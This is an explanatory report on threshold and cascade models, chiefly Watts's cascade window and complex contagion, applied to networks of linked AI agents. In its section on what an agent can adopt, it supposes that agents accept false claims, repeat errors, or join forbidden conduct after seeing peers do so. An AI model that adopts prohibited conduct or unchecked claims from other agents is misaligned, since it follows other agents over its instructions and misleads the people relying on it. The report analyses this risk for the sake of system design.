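# Cascades among linked AI agents: Watts's cascade window and complex contagion

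## Thresholds, networks and linked AI agents: the ideas needed first

A cascade is a chain of events in which individuals take up a behaviour because others they can see have already done so. Fads, strikes and rumours spread this way, and engineers describe some power failures in the same terms. Most cascades stop after a step or two, but a few spread through almost the whole population, often after a shock that looks no different from the many that came to nothing. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts traced much of this pattern to how many others each individual can see. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), the sociologists Centola and Macy showed that behaviour people adopt only after several others have done so can fail to spread along links that carry news and disease well.

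Programs built on language models now read and answer one another's messages, so an error or a bad habit in one can pass to the next. Whether it spreads further depends partly on how readily each program follows others and partly on how developers have linked them. Sociologists studied how readily people follow others before they had much to say about how people are linked.

### Granovetter's crowd

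Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies decisions with two options, where the costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others have chosen each option. His running example was a riot. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so someone who would never start a riot may well join a large one. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining too. People with a threshold of zero will riot even if no one else does, and he called them instigators.

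Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two rioters.

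The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would nonetheless describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He concluded that one cannot safely infer people's dispositions from what the group did.

The arithmetic behind the example is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower. At the next step the rioters are exactly those whose thresholds the present riot satisfies:

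r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the condition for a complete riot in numbers of people. For every whole number L from 0 to one less than the size of the crowd, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. The second crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or lower.

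A real crowd is unlikely to have evenly spaced thresholds. Other distributions give different numbers, but the outcome can still be very sensitive to small changes in the thresholds. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and gradually increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2. He admitted that he saw no obvious sociological reason for the jump.

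He also supposed that each crowd is a random draw of 100 people from a city where thresholds are evenly spread. Such a draw usually leaves gaps in the thresholds that stop the riot before everyone joins. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1, so about half produce one rioter or none. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, solved a closely related case, in which there is always exactly one instigator and everyone else's threshold is random. When thresholds are evenly spread and the crowd of N people is large, the average share that riots is about √(π/2N), or about 12.5% of a crowd of 100 and 1.25% of a crowd of 10,000.

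Part of this fragility comes from treating a threshold as a sharp step. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the step with a smooth curve. A person joins with probability one half when the riot's size equals their threshold, and the probability rises gradually above that size and falls gradually below it. They also let rioters drop out again. A small amount of this randomness in individuals removed most of the unpredictability in the crowd, because someone whose threshold lies beyond a gap in the thresholds occasionally joins early and closes it. This result is relevant to language models, whose output usually varies between runs on the same input.

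### Who can see whom

Everyone in Granovetter's square responds to everyone else. He called this assumption "complete connectedness" and thought it often inappropriate. The 1965 riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles (unrelated to Duncan Watts), for example, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents spread over five days and a wide area.

Granovetter began to address this by letting friends count for more than strangers. In a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out if everyone counts equally. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and each friend counts double, the rioters weigh 63 out of a total of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Simulations for his paper then added friendships of various kinds to the two crowds. In the second crowd they made little difference, and the riot seldom grew past five to ten people.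 In the first, the riot of 100 usually collapsed to a single rioter, because it depended on a delicate sequence that a change in who influences whom can break.

A network is a set of individuals and the links between them, which specify who influences whom. An individual's neighbours are the others whose state it sees, even if they are far away. Its degree, k, is its number of neighbours, and the mean degree, z, is the average of k over the whole network.

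Two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a link between C and D, form a network of six individuals and seven links. A, B, E and F have degree 2, C and D have degree 3, and the mean degree is 14/6, or about 2.3. Clustering measures how often two neighbours of the same individual are also neighbours of each other. A has the highest possible clustering because its only two neighbours, B and C, are linked. C has lower clustering because only one of its three pairs of neighbours, A and B, is linked. The link between C and D is a long tie, meaning a link between parts of a network that are otherwise far apart. Without it, the two triangles would not be connected at all.

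The seed is whoever adopts first, for reasons outside the network. Suppose A is the seed and each of the others adopts once at least half of its neighbours have. One of B's two neighbours, A, has adopted, so B adopts. Two of C's three neighbours have now adopted, so C adopts too. Only one of D's three neighbours, C, has adopted, so D does not adopt and the spread stops at three adopters. If the threshold were a third instead of a half, D would adopt, and E and F would follow.

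### Counts, fractions and the number of sources

A threshold can be a fraction of neighbours, as in that example, or a count of adopters. Granovetter noted that he could use either. The choice makes no difference in a crowd where everyone sees the same 100 people, but it matters when individuals have different numbers of neighbours. A threshold of one third means one adopter for an individual with three neighbours and ten for an individual with thirty.

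Centola and Macy explained that the choice between a fraction and a count of neighbours depends on whether non-adopters have influence. If someone deciding whether to stop littering considers how many neighbours still litter as well as how many have stopped, a fraction is the right measure. A count is right for disease because uninfected neighbours don't protect anyone from a cold. Watts used fractions because he was modelling decisions, where each signal carries less weight as a person receives more of them.

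The six-person network shows the effect of this when links are added. The table gives the final number of adopters, including seeds, first with the seven links above and then with all fifteen possible links, when everybody sees everybody.

| An individual adopts when | Seed A, 7 links | Seed A, 15 links | Seeds A and B, 7 links | Seeds A and B, 15 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neighbour has adopted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
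| 2 neighbours have adopted | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| a third of neighbours have adopted | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| half of neighbours have adopted | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Under the two count rules, the extra links never reduce the number of adopters, and with two seeds they increase it. Under the fraction rules, they can stop the spread. At a threshold of one third, a single seed that reached everyone without the extra links reaches nobody with them, because each of the others now has four neighbours who have not adopted. Centola and Macy note in a footnote that, in general, if non-adopters have no influence, extra links can only help a behaviour spread. If non-adopters do have influence, extra random links still help behaviour that needs a single adopter but strongly hinder behaviour that needs several.

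That last difference is the one between simple and complex contagion. In a simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, and each further exposure acts independently of the others. If a single contact passes on an infection with probability P, then E contacts pass it on with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E. At P = 0.1, ten contacts give about 65%, even if all ten are with the same person. In a complex contagion, adoption usually needs exposure to several adopters, and ten exposures to the same one are not enough. Centola and Macy listed reasons why people might hold out for more than one source, including that a strange story is easier to believe from several people and that a risky act is less risky when others join in. They also showed that the same fraction can describe either kind of contagion. A threshold of one-eighth means one adopter for someone with eight neighbours, which makes the contagion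 simple, but six for someone with forty-eight, which makes it complex.

### What an AI agent can adopt

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a running instance of such a model that can read what others write and take actions, such as running code or sending a message. One model can run as thousands of agents at the same time.

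Agents can become neighbours through API calls, orchestrators and shared tools. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format for requests from one program to another, and an API call is one request and its reply. An agent that calls another learns something about the other's state from the reply. An orchestrator is a program, often an agent itself, that divides a job among other agents and combines their results. It reads output from all of them, while they may read only its instructions, so it is a hub, meaning an individual with far more links than most. A shared tool is any software that several agents use, such as a search index, a code repository, a file of notes or a message board. If agents can write to it as well as read it, it links every writer to every reader, and a board that all the agents read in full comes close to Granovetter's square.

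These links often run one way. Watts describes neighbours as the set of incoming signals relevant to a decision, which suits these links better than the everyday meaning does, although his calculations used networks whose links run both ways.

For an agent, "adopting" can mean at least four things, and an observer can check each from the agent's output. The agent may accept a false claim from another agent's message, which means stating the claim as true or acting on it. It may repeat an error, for instance by using a wrong figure from another agent's report in its own calculation. It may follow a convention, such as a label or file format that the other agents already use. Or it may join in conduct that its instructions forbid.

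There is no reason to expect one threshold for all four. An agent that copies a figure often has no second source for it, so such errors probably spread as simple contagions. Conventions are worth following because others follow them, and agents that use a rival convention pull the other way, which suggests that the threshold is a fraction of neighbours. Training probably raises the threshold for forbidden conduct, and an agent might have to see several others do it before following. These are guesses based on the nature of each case.

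Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured the first of the four directly in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They estimated the probability that an agent adopts a claim given how many of its peers endorse it. The curve was S-shaped, as in a complex contagion, and its threshold varied with the plausibility of the claim, the reliability of the source and the disposition of the agent. This suggests that an agent has a different threshold for each claim, unlike Granovetter's rioters, who each have a single one. A population of identical agents could therefore be hard to persuade of one claim and easy to persuade of another.

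Two assumptions from the older models need care when the individuals are programs. Granovetter derived thresholds from people who weigh costs against benefits. An agent doesn't need to do this, because its threshold can be the point at which its output changes, and Watts placed his own model in a wider class that includes power grid failures. Watts also assumed that an individual never goes back after adopting. An agent can drop a claim when someone corrects it, or when a new session starts without the old messages. But Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a consensus among their agents was far harder to remove than to establish, so the assumption may be roughly right, at least for claims.

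If a developer gives each agent in a large system more neighbours, by adding API calls between agents or by moving them all onto a shared board, the effect on global cascades, Watts's term for large spreads from a tiny seed, depends on how agents respond to their neighbours. Each new link is another route by which the behaviour can arrive. But if agents respond to the fraction of their neighbours that have adopted, each new neighbour that has not adopted also makes them less likely to adopt. Watts found that with fractional thresholds global cascades occur only within a range of mean degree, the cascade window, so a network can have too many links for them as well as too few. If agents respond to the number of neighbours that have adopted, those that have not adopted don't hold them back, and more links can only help the spread. Only measurement can settle which rule agents follow, and for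 which kinds of adoption.

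## Watts, 2002: why large cascades need a middling number of links

Watts derived the cascade window from a simple model of a large number n of individuals. The share of individuals with k neighbours, p_k, is fixed for every k, and the links are otherwise random. Each individual has a threshold φ and adopts once at least that fraction of its neighbours have adopted. A single seed adopts first, and the others then take turns checking their neighbours, in random order, until nobody else changes. A cascade is global if it reaches some fixed share of the network however large n is.

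Watts assumed that adopters never go back. Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, also studied a version in which individuals drop the behaviour when too few of their neighbours have it, and found that the same thresholds allow global cascades in both versions. In the second version, a lone seed may drop the behaviour before its neighbours adopt it, but two neighbouring seeds can keep each other from dropping it.

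### The cascade condition

Short loops are rare in a sparse random network, so the links around the seed branch like a tree. An individual near the seed therefore has only one adopting neighbour at first. If it has k neighbours, the fraction that has adopted is 1/k, and it adopts if φ is at most 1/k, which means k is at most 1/φ. Watts called such individuals vulnerable and the rest stable. With a threshold of 0.18, someone with five neighbours is vulnerable because 1/5 is 0.20, but someone with six is stable because 1/6 is about 0.167.

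Stable individuals stop the early spread, so the behaviour has to travel through vulnerable ones. Watts conjectured that a global cascade is possible only if the vulnerable individuals form a connected cluster that takes up a finite share of the whole network. This condition can be checked without simulating the spread, by deleting every stable individual and its links and seeing whether one giant cluster is left.

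He used generating functions, which handle whole probability distributions at once, to find the point at which that cluster appears. *A simple person's approach to understanding the contagion condition for spreading processes* (Dodds, 2017) reaches the same answer by counting links, which is easier to follow. The count starts from an individual that has just adopted and follows one of its links to a neighbour that has not.

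The chance that this neighbour has k links is k·p_k/z. The factor k is there because a link is ten times as likely to lead to a given individual with ten links as to a given individual with one. Dividing by z, the mean degree, makes the chances add up to one. The chance that a neighbour with k links is vulnerable is ρ_k. If everyone has the same threshold φ, ρ_k is 1 when k is at most 1/φ and 0 otherwise. If thresholds differ, ρ_k is the share of individuals whose threshold is 1/k or lower. A neighbour that adopts can pass the behaviour on along its k − 1 other links.

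Multiplying the three factors and adding up over all k gives the average number of new links that each link passes the behaviour to:

R = Σ (k·p_k / z) · ρ_k · (k − 1)

After t steps, one link has led on average to R^t others. If R is below 1 the spread dies out, and if R is above 1 it can keep growing. Multiplying both sides of R > 1 by z gives the cascade condition as Watts wrote it:

Σ k(k − 1)·ρ_k·p_k > z

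Without ρ_k, this would be the condition for the network itself to have a giant connected part. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, stress this difference because a well-connected network can still have only small, scattered groups of vulnerable individuals. They also point out that the condition shows only that a global cascade is possible. How likely a given seed is to start one, and how far it spreads, need separate calculations.

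Watts's argument was heuristic, but later work has supported it. Lelarge proved the result for random networks whose degrees are not too unequal. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) reaches the same condition through a stability analysis of whether a tiny initial share of adopters grows.

The window exists because R depends on both k(k − 1), which rises with k, and ρ_k, which falls. When z is small, nearly everyone is vulnerable but there are few onward links, so R is below 1. R rises with z until many individuals have too many neighbours for a single adopter to tip them. Beyond that point, the loss of vulnerable individuals outweighs the added routes, and R falls back towards zero, provided nobody has a threshold close to zero. R therefore either crosses 1 twice, at the two edges of the window, or stays below 1. In a simple contagion, the chance of transmission per contact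 is the same for every k, so R keeps rising with z and crosses 1 only once.

Granovetter's square is the extreme case of a high z. Suppose each of the 100 people there has a threshold of 0.18. A lone instigator can't start a riot, because everyone else needs to see 18 rioters. Dodds remarks that the same thresholds can produce a global cascade from a single seed in a sparse network, where people are unaware of most of the population. A person with three neighbours adopts after just one of them does, since one third is above 0.18.

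### The window at a threshold of 0.18

Watts illustrated the condition with a network in which every pair of individuals is linked with the same small probability and everyone has a threshold of 0.18. The degrees then follow the Poisson distribution, p_k = e^(−z)·z^k/k!. An individual is vulnerable if it has at most five neighbours, since 1/0.18 is about 5.6.

For the Poisson distribution, k(k − 1)·p_k equals z²·p_(k−2), because the factors k and k − 1 cancel against k!. The sum over k from 2 to 5 is therefore z² times p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3, and dividing by z gives

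R = z · P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3)

where the last factor is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is 3 or less. At z = 1 that probability is e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 0.368 × 2.667 = 0.981. R is also 0.981, just too low. At z = 3 it is e^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5) = 0.0498 × 13 = 0.647, and R is 1.94, close to the highest value it ever takes. At z = 5.8 it is 0.00303 × 56.1 = 0.170, and R is 0.99, again just too low. The exact crossings are at z = 1.02 and z = 5.76.

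| Mean degree z | P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) | R | Share who are vulnerable | Chance that one random seed starts a global cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.981 | 0.98 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.978 | 1.03 | 99.9% | 6% |
| 3.00 | 0.647 | 1.94 | 92% | 87% |
| 5.00 | 0.265 | 1.33 | 62% | 70% |
| 5.70 | 0.180 | 1.03 | 49% | 11% |
| 5.80 | 0.170 | 0.99 | 48% | 0 |
| 6.14 | 0.139 | 0.85 | 42% | 0 |

The last column is for an infinitely large network and takes one more step. Let h be the chance that the spread along a given link dies out. It dies out if the neighbour at the end is stable, or if the neighbour is vulnerable and the spread dies out along each of its k − 1 other links:

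h = Σ (k·p_k / z) · [(1 − ρ_k) + ρ_k·h^(k−1)]

The value h = 1 always solves this equation, and a second, smaller solution exists only when R is above 1. A seed with k neighbours fails with probability h^k. Averaged over the Poisson distribution, a seed's chance of success is 1 − e^(−z(1−h)). At z = 3, h is 0.31 and the chance is 87%.

The vulnerable cluster holds only 79% of the individuals at that point. The chance of a global cascade is higher because the seed adopts for outside reasons, whatever its threshold, so even a stable seed can start one if it has a neighbour in the vulnerable cluster. Watts called the cluster together with its stable neighbours the extended vulnerable cluster. In simulations, its size matched the frequency of global cascades very closely, but he did not solve for it exactly. Harris, Payne and Dodds later derived a general formula for the chance in *Direct, physically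 motivated derivation of triggering probabilities for spreading processes* (2011).

At the upper edge of the cascade window, almost half of the individuals are still vulnerable, but they are too isolated from one another to spread a global cascade. Vulnerable individuals have few links by definition, and at this density most of those links lead to stable neighbours.

The same calculation for other thresholds shows when the condition has no solution at all.

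| Threshold φ | Most neighbours a vulnerable individual can have | Highest R at any z | Window in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.84 | none |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.37 | 1.11 to 3.86 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 1.94 | 1.02 to 5.76 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 3.81 | 1.00 to 10.66 |

Lelarge showed that a Poisson network has a window only if the threshold φ is 1/4 or lower, and that no random network of the kind he studied has one if φ is above 1/3. Whitney (2009) noted in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* that the threshold affects the condition only through 1/φ rounded down to a whole number. Thresholds of 0.18 and 0.20 therefore have the same window.

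The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a simpler rule, that global cascades occur when z is between 1 and 1/φ. This is a fair approximation at φ = 0.18, where it puts the upper edge at 5.6. At φ = 0.12 it puts the edge at 8.3 instead of 10.7, because many individuals have fewer neighbours than average and can still be vulnerable when the average individual is stable. At φ = 0.30 it predicts a window, although none exists.

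### Why stable individuals follow

So far only the vulnerable have adopted. Near the upper edge, the vulnerable cluster is a small part of the network, about 4% of individuals at z = 5.7. In Watts's simulations, however, a global cascade there reached almost everyone with any connection to the rest.

Watts explains that the vulnerability rule applies only while adopters are scarce. Once the vulnerable cluster, a fixed share of the network, has adopted, some stable individuals have two or more adopting neighbours. With a threshold of 0.18, anyone with six to eleven neighbours needs two. At z = 5.7 that is 49% of the network, and only about 1% need three or more. The first of these stable individuals to adopt usually have more onward links than any vulnerable individual. Their adoption gives others more adopting neighbours, so more individuals reach two. The cascade therefore speeds up as it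 grows, which is the opposite of what happens in its first steps.

Watts thought this explanation plausible but did not claim to have proved it. He said it was far from obvious that such a small cluster should always be enough to topple everything connected to it, although it was in every random network he tried. Lelarge's later proof covered both whether a cascade is possible and how large it is, and confirmed that a small vulnerable cluster can set off a very large cascade.

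### Two kinds of edge

At the sparse edge, cascades stop because there are too few links to connect most individuals. With a mean degree of 1.05, 99.9% of individuals are vulnerable, but the largest connected part of the network contains only about 9% of them. The few stable individuals also have a small effect, because Lelarge describes the spread at this density as running along a thin tree that is "almost a line", which a single individual with many neighbours can cut off. At a threshold of 0.18, the edge is therefore at a mean degree of 1.02, slightly above the point at which a giant connected part first appears.

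Watts simulated networks of 1,000 individuals at this mean degree and found cascades of all sizes, which followed a power law with exponent 3/2. The sizes of connected clusters follow the same law in a random network at the threshold where a giant cluster forms. The cumulative exponent is 1/2, so cascades of at least 100 individuals are about a tenth as common as cascades of at least one. Someone who logged cascades could extrapolate from the frequency of small and medium ones to that of large ones.

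At the dense edge of the window, the network is well connected, but most individuals have too many neighbours for one adopter to tip them. Most seeds have only stable neighbours, so nothing happens. Others tip a small group of vulnerable individuals, and the spread ends there. The frequency of these small cascades falls exponentially with size, so a large one looks practically impossible. But if the spread gets past the first stable individuals, it reaches almost the whole network. In 1,000 trials at a mean degree of 6.14, Watts saw one global cascade, which reached the whole network, and none of intermediate size.

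Global cascades therefore start small and grow gradually as z rises past the lower edge, but at the upper edge they are largest just before they disappear. Lelarge proved this for the Poisson network. He also found that over most of the window it takes fewer than two random seeds on average to start a global cascade, but that this number goes to infinity at both edges. *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (Gleeson and Cahalane, 2007) showed that in some circumstances the size can also jump at the lower edge.

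Lelarge also studied the nodes that do not adopt. Near the sparse edge of the window, they can still form a giant connected group, so the two behaviours coexist on a large scale. Further into the window (only slightly further for Poisson networks), the remaining non-adopters are in small groups surrounded by adopters. A cascade on the dense side of the window therefore leaves hardly any intact group from which the old behaviour could return.

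### The upper edge in finite networks

In theory, a global cascade is impossible at a mean degree of 6.14 because R is 0.85, but Watts saw one there. In his simulations of 10,000 individuals, the upper edge of the cascade window was also somewhat higher than the condition predicts. He attributed the gap to the finite size of the networks. In *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, Whitney worked out what happens in the gap by running thousands of shocks on individual networks and tracing the cascades step by step.

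Above the theoretical edge, the vulnerable individuals are in many small clusters, and about 45% of them have no vulnerable neighbour at all. A seed usually tips none of them. About one time in ten it tips a few, at most a few dozen, and once in several hundred tries the whole network adopts. When that happens, the seed normally has neighbours in two or three vulnerable clusters. Two of the newly tipped individuals happen to share a stable neighbour that needs two adopters, so it adopts. That neighbour is linked to another vulnerable cluster, which then adopts too, and the process repeats. Whitney calls this cluster-hopping. In one cascade he traced, no vulnerable cluster had more than 13 members, but by the twelfth step 145 vulnerable and 155 stable individuals had adopted, and the stable ones were tipping each other.

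Cluster-hopping depends on short loops, but the derivation of the cascade condition assumes there are none, which is exactly true only in an infinitely large network. As networks grow at a fixed z, the largest vulnerable cluster makes up a shrinking share of them (its size grows roughly as n^0.27 in one of Whitney's cases), and a seed with the same few links is less likely to reach it. The simulated edge therefore moves down, but slowly. At a threshold where individuals with up to eight neighbours are vulnerable, it was still near z = 11.6 with 10,000 individuals, compared with 10.66 in theory.

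With a limit of five neighbours, as in Watts's example, Whitney put the simulated edge near 6.5. Watts's 6.14 doesn't fit well with this, because Watts used smaller networks and so should have found a higher edge. A single large cascade in 1,000 trials is a rough basis for placing an edge, so 6.14 is probably best read as a point inside the gap.

Real networks are finite, and many have far fewer than 10,000 nodes. Global cascades therefore remain possible somewhat above the theoretical upper edge, which makes that edge a poor safety limit.

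### Why a record of harmless shocks is weak evidence

Watts described systems near the dense edge as "robust yet fragile", an existing phrase for complex systems that withstand many shocks and then collapse. In network research, the phrase also describes networks with a few hubs, which survive random failures well but fall apart quickly if someone removes the hubs on purpose (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*). In Watts's sense, a system can collapse without anyone choosing a weak point, and the shock that brings it down looks the same beforehand as all those that did nothing.

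Suppose each shock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a global cascade. The probability that 1,000 shocks in a row start no global cascade is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so a run of 1,000 shocks without one is unsurprising. Such a run is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 0.3% per shock. If the system then receives 10,000 more shocks at the original 1 in 1,000 risk, a global cascade is almost certain.

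The sizes of small cascades don't help much either in predicting large ones. Near the sparse edge of the cascade window, medium-sized cascades are a sign that larger ones are possible. Near the dense edge there are no medium-sized cascades, and someone who fitted a curve to the small ones would conclude that a cascade through the whole network should never happen.

A record without global cascades also stops being relevant when the number of links changes, and removing links can make such cascades more likely. In the example above, a very large network with a mean degree of 6.14 has no global cascades. If somebody removes links until the mean degree is 5, a single random seed has a 70% chance of causing one. A developer might well remove links between AI agents to stop errors spreading. If the agents respond to the fraction of their neighbours that have adopted an error, as Watts's individuals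 do, this could move a safe system into the cascade window. The developer would have to keep removing links until the mean degree was close to 1 to bring the system out at the other side.

A network's record under past shocks also doesn't reliably predict how another network of the same kind will behave. Whitney generated ten random networks of 9,000 individuals with almost identical mean degrees, between 11.48 and 11.58, and gave each at least 2,000 single-seed shocks. The number of cascades through the whole network ranged from 0 to 15 per 2,000 shocks, and one network that he ran twice produced 6 and then 12. An eleventh network, with a mean degree of 11.59, produced 188. Its largest vulnerable cluster had 71 members, while the largest in any of the other ten had no more than 36.

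Someone who knows the degrees and thresholds can calculate R without waiting for a rare event, so R is a better guide than a record with no such events. But R was about 0.7 in all eleven of these networks, so it could not have identified the one with 188.

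## 2002 to 2026: what moves the window or removes its upper edge

The calculation of R, the average number of new links to which each link passes the behaviour, assumes a single seed in a very large random network where everyone has the same threshold, links run both ways and nobody drops the behaviour after adopting it. Real systems break all of these assumptions, and researchers have since relaxed them one at a time. Most of these changes move the upper edge of the cascade window, usually to denser networks, and varied thresholds can remove it.

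### Seeds that are a share of the network

*Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (Gleeson and Cahalane) replaces the single seed with a randomly chosen share ρ₀ of the individuals. Their method, which Hackett sets out in *Cascade Dynamics on Complex Networks* (2011), also gives the final size of the spread, which Watts could find only by simulation.

The method picks one individual and arranges the network below it like a family tree, with its neighbours on the next level down, their other neighbours on the level below that, and so on. Adoption moves up the tree. Let x be the chance that an individual has adopted while the one above it has not. Either it was a seed, or enough of its k − 1 neighbours on the level below have adopted. If f(m,k) is the probability that an individual adopts when m of its k neighbours have, then

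x = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k (k·p_k / z) Σ_m C(k−1, m)·x^m·(1 − x)^(k−1−m)·f(m,k)

Here C(k−1, m) is the number of ways to choose m neighbours out of k − 1. The calculation starts with x = ρ₀ and puts each result back into the right-hand side until x stops changing. The individual at the top of the tree has all k of its neighbours below it, so the final share of adopters is

ρ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k p_k Σ_m C(k, m)·x^m·(1 − x)^(k−m)·f(m,k)

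For Watts's rule, f(m,k) is 1 when m/k is at least φ and 0 otherwise. The equations also work with other response functions, including a curve measured on AI agents.

While x is small, the first equation is close to x = ρ₀ + R·x + A·x². The R term covers individuals that one adopting neighbour can tip, and A mostly reflects those that need two. When R is below 1, the spread from a small seed stops at a small value of x that solves this equation. If 4·A·ρ₀ is greater than (1 − R)², no such value exists and the spread continues through the network. At a threshold of 0.18 and a mean degree of 6.14, R is 0.85 and A is about 13.6, so the largest seed from which the spread still stops early is about 0.04%, or four individuals in 10,000.

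Gleeson and Cahalane used seeds of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% with this threshold. The upper edges in the table were calculated for this report by solving their equation.

| Seed | Upper edge of the window (mean degree) |
|---|---|
| One individual in a very large network | 5.8 |
| 0.1% of individuals | 6.4 |
| 0.5% of individuals | 7.6 |
| 1% of individuals | 9.2 |

When Hackett repeated their simulations on networks of 100,000 individuals, the final sizes agreed closely with the equations. The review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) calls the effect of a seed as small as 0.1% dramatic. At a mean degree of 7, for example, the final share of adopters is about 0.4% with a seed of 0.1% and more than 99% with a seed of 0.5%.

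The whole shift comes from individuals with two or more adopting neighbours. If only single exposures counted, a global cascade would require R > 1/(1 − ρ₀), which is slightly harder to meet than R > 1 because seeds have already adopted and cannot adopt again.

The number of initial seeds matters for AI agents because many of them can go wrong at once for the same reason. A wrong entry in a file that 1% of the agents read makes all of those agents seeds. Testing the system by corrupting one agent at a time would reveal little about that case, because a network can absorb any single seed and still collapse when 1% of its members adopt together.

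### Unequal numbers of neighbours

In the Poisson networks used so far, most individuals have a similar number of neighbours. Watts also tried a power-law distribution, in which most individuals have few neighbours and a few have very many. These networks were much less vulnerable to random shocks than Poisson networks with the same mean degree and the same threshold for everyone. Their vulnerable individuals have few links and so are poorly placed to spread a cascade, and the hubs, which hold a large share of the links, are stable.

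Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal found the same tendency with another family of degree distributions and a threshold of 0.25. As they made the degrees more unequal, the window narrowed and could disappear. They warn that the result depends on how they varied the distribution and is not a universal law.

A shock that starts at a hub is more likely to cause a global cascade, because each of the hub's neighbours is another chance to reach the vulnerable cluster. Watts estimated that near either edge of the window, the best-connected individual is about k_max/z times as likely as an average one to start a global cascade, where k_max is its number of neighbours. Even in a Poisson network of 10,000 individuals, the largest degree is typically about 7 when the mean is 1.05 and about 17 when the mean is 5.7, which gives ratios of roughly 7 and 3. For a threshold of 0.18, the calculation in the previous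 section gives the best-connected individual a chance of about 32% near the sparse edge and 31% near the dense edge, compared with 6% and 11% for a random seed. The ratios between these chances are a little lower than Watts's estimate because the chance grows less than proportionally with the number of neighbours.

Watts concluded that hubs are the critical triggers in sparse networks. In dense networks, he thought individuals with an average number of links would trigger most global cascades because there are so many of them.

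Hackett applied Gleeson and Cahalane's equations to larger seeds drawn entirely from the best-connected 10% of individuals. Such a seed has roughly the same effect as a random seed whose size is multiplied by the ratio of the top tenth's mean degree to the whole network's, and this approximation was most accurate at the dense edge. In a Poisson network with a mean degree of 8, the top tenth have about 13.3 neighbours on average, so a 0.5% seed drawn from them is equivalent to a random seed of about 0.8%. At that density and a threshold of 0.18, a random seed has to exceed about 0.6% to tip the network, so a 0.5% seed would fail if chosen at random but succeed if drawn from the hubs. Hackett found that hub seeds never caused much larger cascades than random seeds, but caused them over a wider range of mean degree.

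Whitney rewired networks above the theoretical upper edge so that individuals tended to link to others of similar degree, without changing anyone's degree. Cascades through the whole network became more frequent. R does not include this pattern because it is calculated as if the degrees at the two ends of a link were unrelated.

### Mixed thresholds

Variety in thresholds widens the cascade window, unlike variety in degrees, which narrows it. Watts drew individuals' thresholds from a bell curve and widened the curve while keeping its centre fixed. Cascades could then occur over a wider range of both mean degrees and average thresholds. Someone who is easy to tip because of a low threshold can still have many neighbours, so they can spread the behaviour much better than someone who is easy to tip only because they have few.

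A mixture of two kinds of individual shows how far this can go. The following example is this reference's own calculation. Suppose that a share q of individuals adopts after any single exposure, however many neighbours they have, and that everyone else has a threshold of 0.18. In a Poisson network the easily led individuals contribute q·z to R, because each of them passes the behaviour on to z others on average. The others contribute what they did before, scaled down by their share. Global cascades are therefore possible when

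q·z + (1 − q)·z·P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1

As z grows, the second term rises and then falls to nearly zero, but the first keeps rising. At q = 5% and z = 10, the terms are 0.50 and 0.10, so R is 0.60 and a tiny seed can't start a global cascade. At z = 20, the first term alone reaches 1.

| Share q who adopt after any single exposure | Cascades possible from z of about | Impossible from | Possible again from |
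|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | never |
| 1% | 1.0 | 5.9 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 6.6 | just under 20 |
| 9% | 1.0 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | no upper edge | |

For q = 5%, cascades are possible at mean degrees from about 1.0 to 6.6, impossible from 6.6 to just under 20, and possible at every density above that. The gap closes when q is about 9.2%. A developer who relied on dense links to stop cascades would need to know whether one agent in ten follows the first message it sees, and could not learn this from the average threshold.

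A cascade counts as global once it reaches some fixed share of the network, and that share may be small. In Gleeson and Cahalane's equations, at q = 5% and a mean degree of 30, a successful cascade stops at about 3% of the network. Someone with 30 neighbours and a threshold of 0.18 needs six adopters among them and almost never has that many, so the behaviour stays mostly among the easily led. At q = 10% and the same mean degree, the easily led persuade enough of the others that the rest follow, and nearly everybody adopts. So the cascades that return at high density endanger the whole network only if there are enough easily led members for the others to start following them.

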